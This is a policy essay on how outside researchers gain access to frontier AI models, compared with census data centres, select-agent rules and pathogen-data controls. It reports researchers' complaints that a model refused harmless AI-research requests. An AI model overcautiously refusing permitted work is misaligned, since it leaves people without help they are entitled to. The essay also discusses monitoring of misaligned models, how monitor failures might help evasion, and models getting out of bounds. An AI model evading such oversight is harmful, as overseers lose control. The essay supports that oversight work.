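Companies other than OpenAI have also sold fine-tuning. In 2024, Amazon's cloud service began offering it for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, and Google has sold tuning of its Gemini models. These are also commercial products, and their owners can withdraw them.

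Fine-tuning open-weight models is a steadier alternative. Tinker became generally available in December 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it could by then train Kimi K2, a model with 1 trillion weights. A small team can therefore work on a model as large as the one in the example above without owning any accelerators.

Tinker changes quickly as well. According to the cloud company Beam (2026), it retired all the models it launched with in June 2026. In July it raised its prices for running models by about 50% and for training them by about 10%, citing the cost of computing. The increases affect reinforcement learning most, because it requires the model to generate so much text. But researchers can still take the weights of a retired open model to another service or a university computer, which they can't do with a retired closed model.

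Researchers can study many questions with open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab lists several that require fine-tuning a model, such as whether safeguards survive further training and whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed. It also asks whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If they can, outsiders could do useful work with far less computing power.

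None of this shows what a particular closed model would do after hostile fine-tuning. A result from Kimi K2 might not apply to it, because its provider may have used different data or methods. For that question, whether the provider will run the fine-tuning job matters more than who pays for it.

### What each payer can ask for

Provider credits are simple to run and probably cost the provider less than their face value. But they let the provider choose the researchers, who may be studying its products. Anthropic's rules for its AI for Science program let the company pick recipients "in its sole discretion" (Anthropic, 2026).

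Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) shows how much control a payer can have over research. The company claims no ownership of the research and encourages publication under an open licence, but researchers must get its written approval before publishing any paper that uses its materials or mentions it. The company also gets a permanent licence to use the work, including to train its own models, and won't pay university overheads. Researchers can avoid these conditions by paying for open-weight fine-tuning some other way, but those studying a closed model have fewer alternative sources of access.

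OpenAI has also tried paying without running the program itself. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that UK AISI created, according to the Future of Life Institute. If the fund's managers choose the projects, OpenAI should have less influence over each one. At the median insider's rate of $150,000 a year, the money would cover AI help for 50 researchers for one year. At the 90th-percentile rate, it would cover four.

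Governments can pay more directly by building computers for researchers. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on public and donated machines. In 2025 the UK opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 accelerators. Full fine-tuning of the trillion-weight model would occupy about 170 of these, or 3%, so a public facility of this size could host some demanding studies. A government might favour research that suits its priorities, but unlike an AI developer, it has no product to protect.

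A public computer is most useful for studying open-weight models. Researchers could study a closed model there only if the provider sent its weights to a facility run by someone else. Hardware enclaves might eventually make this acceptable, though none of the enclave trials included fine-tuning. A government could instead buy time on the provider's own machines, which keeps the weights in place but lets the provider control the schedule. A government could also require access by law.

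Philanthropists are the other possible source of funding. Some people in AI safety argued in 2026 that outside groups could cover even steeply rising bills if providers sold them access to their best internal models without a markup. They thought donors might have billions of dollars to spend during the most critical period, and suggested that donors invest in computing power or related assets beforehand so their funds would grow if prices rose. If the money still ran short, researchers with working access could at least show what a subsidy would achieve.

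Giving a hundred outside researchers each the same inference budget as OpenAI's median researcher would cost $15 million a year. Matching the 90th percentile would cost $175 million. Large donors could afford the lower figure, and perhaps the higher one. But this argument is mostly about using models to speed up outsiders' own work. People who want to study a model would also need to fine-tune it and access its internals, which takes extra engineering.

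Donors give researchers some independence from the provider, but they bring their own preferences, and if only a few of them fund a field, researchers may avoid questions those donors dislike. Money alone also doesn't secure a supply of chips or a place in the queue. In August, OpenAI's own teams absorbed most of the capacity that its new rules freed within a week. A donor supporting a long study would therefore need a contract that reserves computing time, fixes the price and keeps the model available until the work is finished.

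## When the protected asset belongs to the company being studied

When a statistical agency gives an economist access to its data, it puts other people's secrets at risk. The firms in its records never chose to take part in the study, so the law obliges the agency to protect them. An AI provider that gives a researcher access to its model mainly risks its own secrets, such as its weights, training methods and internal test results. The provider is usually also the subject of the research, and an unflattering result could drive away customers or attract a regulator's attention.

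### What changes when the owner controls access

Consent is simpler when an AI provider owns the protected asset, because it can share its own weights or methods with anyone, on any terms the two sides agree to. In the Census Bureau's sample import study, by contrast, the economists needed a purpose the law permits and a review by the tax authorities, because the Bureau couldn't waive the firms' confidentiality for them.

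An AI provider can refuse researchers as freely as the Census Bureau can, since they have no right to access in either case. However, the Bureau gains little by keeping researchers out and often benefits from the faults they find. A provider also wants to know about faults in its model, but it may prefer to be the only one who knows. If it turns down a study of whether its model deceives people, those people will probably never hear of the refusal, and they generally have no legal right to the answer.

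Researchers also depend on the provider for ordinary access. Harrington and Vermeulen found that providers enforcing their terms of service could suspend researchers for testing a model, and that few had an adequate appeals process. A provider can also stop giving a researcher free credits.

A company being studied also has a reason to tamper with the evidence. Beers and Toner mention that a company could cheat in an audit by deleting records of what its model produced or by substituting a different model. They say that future versions of OpenMined's setup could include checks against both. The Census Bureau could in principle give economists doctored records, but it would have little to gain.

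### How ordinary research can leak a model's value

Distillation means training a new model on another model's outputs so that the new model copies some of the other's abilities. Safety researchers can produce training data for this by accident. If an evaluator asks a model thousands of hard questions and saves the answers for grading, a competitor could train a model on those questions and answers.

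Deeper access to a model produces records that are more useful to both evaluators and competitors. A model's raw written reasoning, which providers often hide from customers, can show an evaluator that the model was planning to cheat, but it can also show a competitor how the model solves problems.

Statisticians face a milder version of this problem, so the Census Bureau watches how many estimates a project releases. A similar limit would do more damage to research on AI models, because evaluators often need to read thousands of complete answers.

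A competitor can also learn from a provider's training methods, data pipelines or alignment techniques. Hurel and colleagues call this capability reconstruction. They wrote their framework for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The framework's seven risk categories are model theft (which includes distillation), capability reconstruction, model manipulation, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that outlasts its authorised period. The framework lists weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome.

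The taskforce's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" that it helps meaningfully, and "low" that it helps only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

| What the evaluator can reach | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Safeguard bypass | Weaponisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
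| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, with changes | Medium | Not applicable | High | High |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium |
| Test data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Medium | Low |

The first two risks mostly threaten the provider's business and the last two mostly threaten everyone else, although a stolen model also endangers the public if the thief removes its safeguards. Access to training data rates high for reconstruction but only medium for weaponisation, so a provider that withholds the data is probably protecting its competitive position at least as much as the public. Changing a model's internals rates high for weaponisation, so a provider has a stronger safety argument for restricting it.

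The proposed controls have a similar split. Hurel and colleagues make the provider alone responsible for approving access on a need-to-know basis and reviewing the evaluator's queries when the risk is capability reconstruction, but make both parties responsible for such procedures for every other risk. They also suggest contract terms that forbid evaluators from logging data in a way that would help distillation. These terms would be awkward to enforce, because evaluators usually need to keep the model's answers to support their findings.

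Google funded the project, and people from frontier AI companies took part in its workshops. Providers have an interest in making outside access look dangerous, so the ratings deserve some caution. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. But they also argue against blanket restrictions, which a provider looking for an excuse to deny access would not want them to do.

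Their real examples give little evidence that evaluators are a major source of leaks. Only Meta's LLaMA leak involved outsiders who had received a model for research. The main distillation example is OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models by querying them on a large scale through the API. Such attempts remain a concern, and OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a post from 30 September 2026 about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

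Refusing a researcher does little to stop distillation if a competitor can buy the same replies as any other customer. The provider has a stronger case for refusing when the researcher wants an unreleased model or raw reasoning that customers never see. Even then, the provider could use a hardware enclave or limit what leaves the secure environment.

### Other people's interests in a model

Besides its own secrets, a provider holds logs of users' conversations, which may include medical questions, legal problems or confidential work. A provider that lets researchers study these logs is a custodian in the ordinary sense, and the controls of a research data center fit well. Beers and Toner say that the simple OpenMined setup, in which approved code runs on hidden data, could already support such research. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that none of the providers they examined shared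 any information about usage trends.

Training data also involve other people, who may want different things. Someone whose address is in the data presumably wants it kept private. A novelist may want researchers to examine the data to find out whether the provider copied her books. Harrington and Vermeulen report that leading providers withheld training data because of legal and reputational risks as well as competition. Withholding the data therefore protects the first person's interests but may work against the novelist's.

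Statistical agencies rarely have this problem, because the firms in their records usually want confidentiality. A provider can't assume that refusing access to training data is the safe choice for everyone the data concern.

### How platforms invoke trade secrets

Large online platforms both hold data about their users and own the algorithms that rank posts, and they are often the subject of the research. The EU's Digital Services Act therefore had to deal with trade secrets when it gave vetted researchers a way to access platform data.

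Under Article 40(5), a platform that lacks the data, or thinks access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets, has 15 days to ask the national regulator to amend the request. It can't refuse on its own, and Article 40(6) requires it to propose at least one other way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. The Act's introductory text adds that commercial interests shouldn't lead to a refusal of data the research needs.

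Suppose researchers want to know whether a platform's algorithm promotes diet videos to teenagers with eating disorders. The platform might object that the requested ranking data would reveal how the algorithm works. It would then have to suggest an alternative, such as a secure environment where the researchers could compare recommendations without copying the data. That requirement makes it harder for a platform to stop a study altogether by claiming a trade secret.

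The European Commission adopted the detailed rules, known as a delegated act, in July 2025, and they took effect on 29 October. The platform must publish an overview of the data it holds so that researchers know what to ask for. The regulator sets the conditions for access, which can include confidentiality terms and a secure processing environment, so a platform that claims trade secrets will often be arguing for stricter conditions. If it still disagrees with the regulator, it can seek mediation.

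Two early enforcement actions concerned Article 40(12), a separate right to publicly accessible data, so they did not test this system. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. If platforms resist giving researchers public data, they will probably resist requests for internal data even more.

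An AI provider has less reason than a platform to negotiate, since Article 40 gives researchers data and not access to the model itself.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have kept back

METR's recent work with Anthropic shows how much readers of a redacted report can miss. Anthropic published a redacted version of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which covers catastrophic risks from its models. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed the section on misalignment using the fuller internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

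After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have withheld the examples for security rather than to look better, since a description of how monitoring failed might help someone evade it, or help a model do so if it ended up in training data. But whatever the reason, if the reviewers were right, people who read only the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

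METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is a deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its high-level conclusions about risk are public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

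Anthropic's explanation fits two motives equally well. A company might withhold this information to stay ahead of its rivals, or because it thinks faster AI development is dangerous, even if it doesn't care about profits. An outside reader can't tell how much each motive mattered, and perhaps Anthropic's staff couldn't either.

The redactions matter more because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might interpret it differently but can't check it. METR did at least publish its disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

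Redactions mattered much less in an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. That exercise looked at misalignment in agents used inside the companies. Evidence about how quickly a company is improving its research is presumably more useful to competitors, which might explain the difference.

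OpenAI has had similar control over what evaluators publish. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version with reduced safeguards, under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post. Unlike a statistical agency's disclosure officer, a communications team also has to think about how the company looks.

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 go further. If OpenAI hasn't released a model by the proposed publication date, they treat the model's outputs, and any work the evaluator produced using it, as confidential. If an evaluator found a model so dangerous that OpenAI canceled its release, the evaluator would need OpenAI's written approval to publish that finding. The same rule would cover a version with reduced safeguards that OpenAI never intends to release. One of the excerpts ends the duty of confidentiality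 after two years, except for trade secrets.

### From employee-like access to embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge, and details of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had recently alarmed people in the field. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

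Each has a different assignment:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Chooses its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
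| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What models' internal activity reveals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of its terms. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as selected tests and many past transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

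Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control and can report which requests OpenAI declined and whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the deal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it cannot request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

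Apollo has to be more careful with what employees tell it. If an engineer mentioned that a safety monitor was off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if it found independent proof or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing but not what, as with the asterisk in a suppressed table.

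Critics think these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She noted that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

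Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek official statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

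The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) takes a middle position in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He considers the chosen organisations credible and welcomes the program, which OpenAI wasn't forced to start. He thinks the program plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, but clearly doesn't meet Altman's September pledge. He also describes Goodfire's role as close to contract work.

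A narrow assignment isn't unusual. The Census Bureau's ban on casual browsing rarely hurts an economist who arrives with a clear question about imports. But an assessor looking for problems a company has missed may need to browse, because an assessor can't request a document without knowing it exists. Von Arx makes this point about talking with employees, who can tell outsiders what they are overlooking.

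The pilots may still broaden. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a more complete assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

### Safeguards that get in the way of AI research

A provider can also restrict research through the public version of its model. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, some outside researchers complained that it refused harmless requests about AI development. One said it blocked anything involving the first stage of training, even for toy models, and suspected that Anthropic cared more about competition than safety. Another had used it extensively to work on unusual model designs without trouble. These are a few people's experiences, and some of the refusals may have come from filters meant for biology.

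Anthropic's official safety argument is that AI systems able to automate AI research could lead to catastrophe, and its August risk report sets a threshold for that ability. On this view, a model that helps anyone build better AI is hazardous, much like one that helps with cyberattacks. But a filter that blocks this help would also make it harder for a competitor to use Anthropic's model to catch up. The safety argument is weakest for a student experimenting with a tiny model, who is unlikely to speed up frontier AI development.

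A filter that blocks AI research creates a more serious problem for evaluators, who can't easily use the filtered model to measure how good it is at AI research. METR received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, which shows that a provider can make exceptions for evaluators. A provider that filters public access this way could offer a similar exception to safety researchers, especially those who have no plans to build a competing model.

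### Who should decide what stays secret

An independent decision-maker could make some of these choices instead of the provider. Transluce can take disputes over access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and is meant to be independent of management. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete report, so someone outside management will know what the public version leaves out. But the foundation has a financial stake in OpenAI, and the committee's members may feel some loyalty to the organisation they oversee.

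Decisions about redactions would be more convincing if an outside body made them. Harrington and Vermeulen want such a body to select researchers, and it could also rule on redactions. It would have to read the secret material, as courts and arbitrators already do in trade-secret disputes. It could then uphold a redaction that hid a way around a safeguard and reject one that only spared the company embarrassment. Evidence that might speed up competitors would be harder to judge, because the commercial and safety reasons for hiding it overlap. The body could let the company withhold the details of such evidence but require it to publish a summary that both sides accept as fair.

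Qualified people would be hard to find, because many who understand frontier models work for a provider, used to work for one or hope to. A government body might have reasons to keep a finding quiet, for instance if it was using the model itself.

A legal duty to give access would help researchers no provider wants to invite. The EU's Code of Practice already requires its signatories to give evaluators access, though Charnock and colleagues found the terms vague. It mainly serves people who assess whether a model is dangerous, so an academic with an unusual question could still get no access. Beers and Toner point to a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, that would require social media companies to open internal data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation has vetted. They suggest a similar law could make AI companies accept important research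 they would rather decline.

The main weakness of such a law is that a provider could comply with it poorly. A platform can satisfy a data request by delivering a file, but deep access to a model requires working software, computing power and staff who answer questions. A reluctant provider could be slow to supply all of these. Forcing the provider to admit more people would also increase the chance that someone misuses the model.

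The duty to propose alternatives in Article 40(6) would be worth copying. A provider that refused to show researchers its training data might instead have to run their searches on the data and return the counts. Such a rule wouldn't settle every dispute, but it would make vague appeals to trade secrets less useful. Beers and Toner also want researchers to have legal protection against account suspensions and lawsuits. That protection would burden providers much less than deep access would.

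A right to publish would address secrecy more directly. The Digital Services Act requires vetted researchers to commit to publishing their results free of charge, whereas OpenAI's 2025 contracts required the company's approval for publication. The newer agreements are better on this point, since Anthropic can't block METR's embedded evaluators from publishing their conclusions.

Providers have a fair argument for some delay in publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers have long given software companies time to repair a flaw, often 90 days. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves this approach mainly for security vulnerabilities, meaning reproducible flaws that malicious people could soon exploit and that the developer can feasibly fix.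 It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. A fixed deadline would prevent providers from using a repair period to block publication indefinitely.

METR's November assessment shows that a right to publish conclusions is worth less when the evidence stays hidden. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about material that METR says experts could interpret in several ways. A second team with the same access could check that judgement without making the evidence public. The provider shouldn't be the only one to choose that team.

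## Access rules built around hazards instead of privacy

Research data centers protect information about people, but governments also have rules for scientists who work with things that could kill people. In the United States, one set covers dangerous germs and toxins, and another covers experiments that could make a germ more dangerous. These rules address the kind of harm people fear from frontier models, so they may be a closer precedent.

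### How the Select Agent Program works

A select agent is a germ or toxin that the US government lists because it could severely threaten people, animals or plants. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us* page, the list has 63 entries, including the anthrax bacterium, the smallpox virus and ricin. In 2024, 230 organisations were registered to possess at least one of them.

Congress built the program in response to two incidents. In 1995 a microbiologist bought three vials of plague bacteria under false pretences, and the next year Congress ordered a list of dangerous agents and rules for transferring them. After the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, Congress limited who could have access to the agents and strengthened oversight of their possession.

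Before the work starts, the laboratory must register and the FBI must assess each person who will have access. An archived government FAQ, *Security Risk Assessments*, describes the assessment as an electronic records check for anything that legally bars the person, such as a serious criminal conviction. The laboratory must also identify the person as having a legitimate need. For the riskiest agents, known as Tier 1, it must run its own program to assess people's suitability both before and after they get access. The Federal Select Agent Program defines access broadly, so a cleaner who could get hold of an agent needs approval even without ever touching it.

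During the work, the laboratory keeps records of what it holds, and a designated official inspects every registered area once a year. Government inspectors also visit, sometimes unannounced. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024. At laboratories with Tier 1 agents, inspectors review the suitability records and interview staff.

If an agent goes missing or escapes, or a worker is exposed to one, even through a needlestick, the laboratory must report it promptly. The program can suspend or revoke a registration, and serious cases can lead to fines or criminal penalties. But these rules cover the agents themselves, and nobody from the program reviews the scientist's paper before publication the way the Census Bureau would.

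The program says that since 2003 it has had no confirmed theft from a registered organisation, no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illness among the public from regulated work. That is a good record, but thefts of living things are hard to confirm. Bacteria grow, so someone could take a few cells and leave the number of vials unchanged. The program has also had serious lapses. In 2015 the US Defense Department found that an Army laboratory in Utah had for years sent out anthrax samples that it wrongly believed were dead.

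### How reviewers judge risky experiments

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but others could misuse its results. The select agent rules depend mainly on which germ a laboratory holds, while dual-use review depends on how an experiment might change that germ.

A 2024 policy on such research was about to take effect in May 2025 when President Trump issued an executive order calling for its replacement. The order also paused federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a germ or toxin more dangerous. The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it evade immunity and reviving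 an extinct one.

Before applying for funding, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project might produce one of these outcomes. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps weigh the risks and benefits. If the funder is interested, the committee and the scientist write a plan to keep the work out of the banned category. An independent government board then has about 90 days to make a recommendation.

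During the work, the scientist must keep checking for new risks, and the committee reviews the plan at least once a year. If the project may have crossed into the banned category, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A plan can require the scientist to warn a journal before submitting a paper, and the policy encourages journals to review such papers more strictly. The board can audit up to 25% of the statements declaring that a project raises no concern. Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

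Much of this system did not yet exist when the policy came out. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects flagged under the 2025 order would stay paused until the guidance and the new board were ready. In mid-November, just before the guidance was due, the list of rule changes in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* still showed the pause in place.

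The pause affected some research that doesn't look especially dangerous. The Chinese report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) says that about half of the 40 paused projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight but thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, sees it as an attempt to discourage all research on infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the broad bans to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. A critic quoted in Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap the new board would fill and who would choose its members.

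The policy caused some of this trouble by deliberately replacing a list with a judgement about risk. A laboratory can look up whether it holds a select agent, but it has to judge whether an experiment has a "non-trivial" chance of a bad outcome. Anyone writing rules for AI models would face the same choice, and a list of dangerous models would go out of date much faster than a list of germs.

The policy mostly does not cover computational work. Scientists may use software to design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. The full rules apply once scientists plan to make the agent. A model that is good at designing viruses therefore falls largely outside the policy, as do the data that gave it that ability.

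### Data that could teach a model to design a virus

A virus's genetic sequence contains no personal information, so a statistical agency would have no reason to restrict access to it. But a model trained on many such sequences might help someone design a more dangerous virus. For that reason, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes restricting a small share of new biological data.

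They base this partly on experiments with Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants. The model then did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. Some of the same authors fine-tuned it on sequences from human viruses, and it improved, including at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This suggests that withholding data can limit a model, but that anyone with both the model and the missing data can undo much of the limit.

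Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what a model could learn from them:

| Level | What a model could learn | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, logs, limits on download speed |
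| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or evade tests | The above, plus accredited identity, hardware keys and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease, escape immunity or resist treatment | The above, plus approval of each use and a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What would make potential pandemic viruses worse than their known natural forms | The above, plus screening in advance and closer tracking of users |

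At its top two levels, the proposal resembles a research data center, and Bloomfield and colleagues organise its controls under the Five Safes. However, the output check would cover dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions as well as private information. Researchers also couldn't export the weights of models trained on high-hazard data, so at least this data-access proposal already covers a dangerous model as an output. The environment would be expensive because it would need enough computing power to train AI, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform.

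They also want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules that apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. These protections matter because NIH committees could take months to decide on a request for human genetic data, scientists complained that some refusals seemed arbitrary, and appealing was difficult or impossible.

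The scientific basis for the levels is still uncertain. The scheme assumes that a model needs data on how a virus behaves, as well as its sequence, to learn the most dangerous skills. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this works broadly. Political support is also less specific than it may sound. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a framework for controlling such data, but Bloomfield and colleagues describe what the researchers endorsed as an entreaty, which is weaker than support for these particular levels.

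*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the concern that restrictions could also slow the response to a new disease. The proposal would lift controls on data about a germ causing a significant outbreak. This exemption would presumably help least in the first weeks, when nobody knows whether the outbreak is significant.

A related proposal applies levels to the models themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, rates tools from 1 to 4. A level 3 tool might design variants of a virus used in gene therapy so that they evade a patient's existing immunity. Users would have to verify their identity and give a reason before downloading the tool, but they could use it through an API with only a verified identity, because the host could still watch for unusual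 requests and cut them off. Outside controls matter more for such tools than for chatbots because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, biological models can't recognize intent or refuse a request.

### What vetting has to predict

When the Census Bureau vets an economist, it mainly needs to know whether the economist will keep the data confidential. A provider that gives someone a dangerous model has to predict whether that person will cause harm, deliberately or by mistake, and whether their workplace can keep the model from getting out.

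The Select Agent Program addresses intent through records checks and suitability programs, competence through training, and containment through the registration and inspection of buildings. AI evaluators need all three as well. UK AISI and Irregular had good intentions and plenty of expertise in the summer of 2026, and models still got out of bounds.

Most of the practical checks in Carter and Butchello's proposal establish who somebody is. For the riskier tools, the host might hold a video call, look at government identification and check for publications. At level 4 it would also look at grant documents or contact a colleague who knows about the project. Companies that make DNA to order go further when a sequence resembles one from a dangerous germ, often asking for a biosafety officer's signed approval. These checks make it harder for an outsider to pose as a scientist, but a real scientist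 with bad intentions would pass them.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, sent the letters used in the anthrax attacks. He died before any trial. If the FBI is right, the attacker had excellent credentials and an obvious professional reason for access. The case also shows why vetting for competence is awkward, since a more skilful researcher is less likely to have an accident but could do much more damage on purpose.

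Credential checks also exclude honest people. Carter and Butchello warn that checks of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Some of the experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted the evidence reviewed by a person instead of an automated system. Human review would be fairer to unusual applicants, but it would cost more and leave more room for prejudice.

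### Who gets trusted access to AI models

Providers already run access programs built around hazards, mostly hacking. A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so providers block much of this help for ordinary customers and offer more of it to people they trust.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program take applications from people and organisations doing legitimate security work. Approved applicants get help that the provider's hacking safeguards would otherwise block. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* also lists GPT-5.5 Cyber, a special version of an OpenAI model, among the tiers for security professionals.

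Anthropic's Project Glasswing is more selective. It gives organisations that run important software access to the company's Mythos models so they can find and fix flaws in their own systems. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. When it launched Mythos 5 that month, it gave Glasswing partners access first, in collaboration with the US government.

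The model stays on the provider's servers in such programs, so the provider can log requests and withdraw access. But the terms are much less clear than the select agent rules. RUSI reports that some security researchers don't understand what type of access they have or how freely they can test a model's abilities.

Safety researchers often don't fit the criteria. A group that studies whether models deceive people has no power grid or web browser to protect, so even perfect security wouldn't make it an obvious Glasswing partner. But safeguards against hacking can interfere with its work. Some researchers who work on controlling untrustworthy models said in mid-2026 that these safeguards had become a serious obstacle. People in the field also said that Apollo Research, one of the best-known evaluators, could use Anthropic's Fable 5 only with the model's AI research filters on. They knew of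 no program that let outsiders apply to have those filters removed.

*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, recommends that models refuse the most dangerous category of requests from everyone except safety researchers checking that developers have removed the related information from the training data. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could get answers to requests in the next category. But *BioTIER* notes that nobody has systematically deployed user verification for AI biosecurity.

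### The US government as gatekeeper

In June 2026 the US government became directly involved in these decisions. According to RUSI, an executive order early that month set up a voluntary arrangement that lets the government preview certain models before any other trusted partner. A classified threshold determines which models the arrangement covers.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for all customers instead of trying to separate them by nationality. The dispute concerned national security in general and a possible way around the model's safeguards.

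In mid-June, a researcher in London could not have gained access even with a good project and a secure laboratory. The cut-off did not last for everyone, since UK AISI, a foreign government body, was testing Mythos 5 by late July. The new policy on biological research also restricts foreigners, by denying federal money to work that involves countries or organisations of concern. This is narrower than excluding everyone who isn't American, because it applies only to those on a list that officials must review every year.

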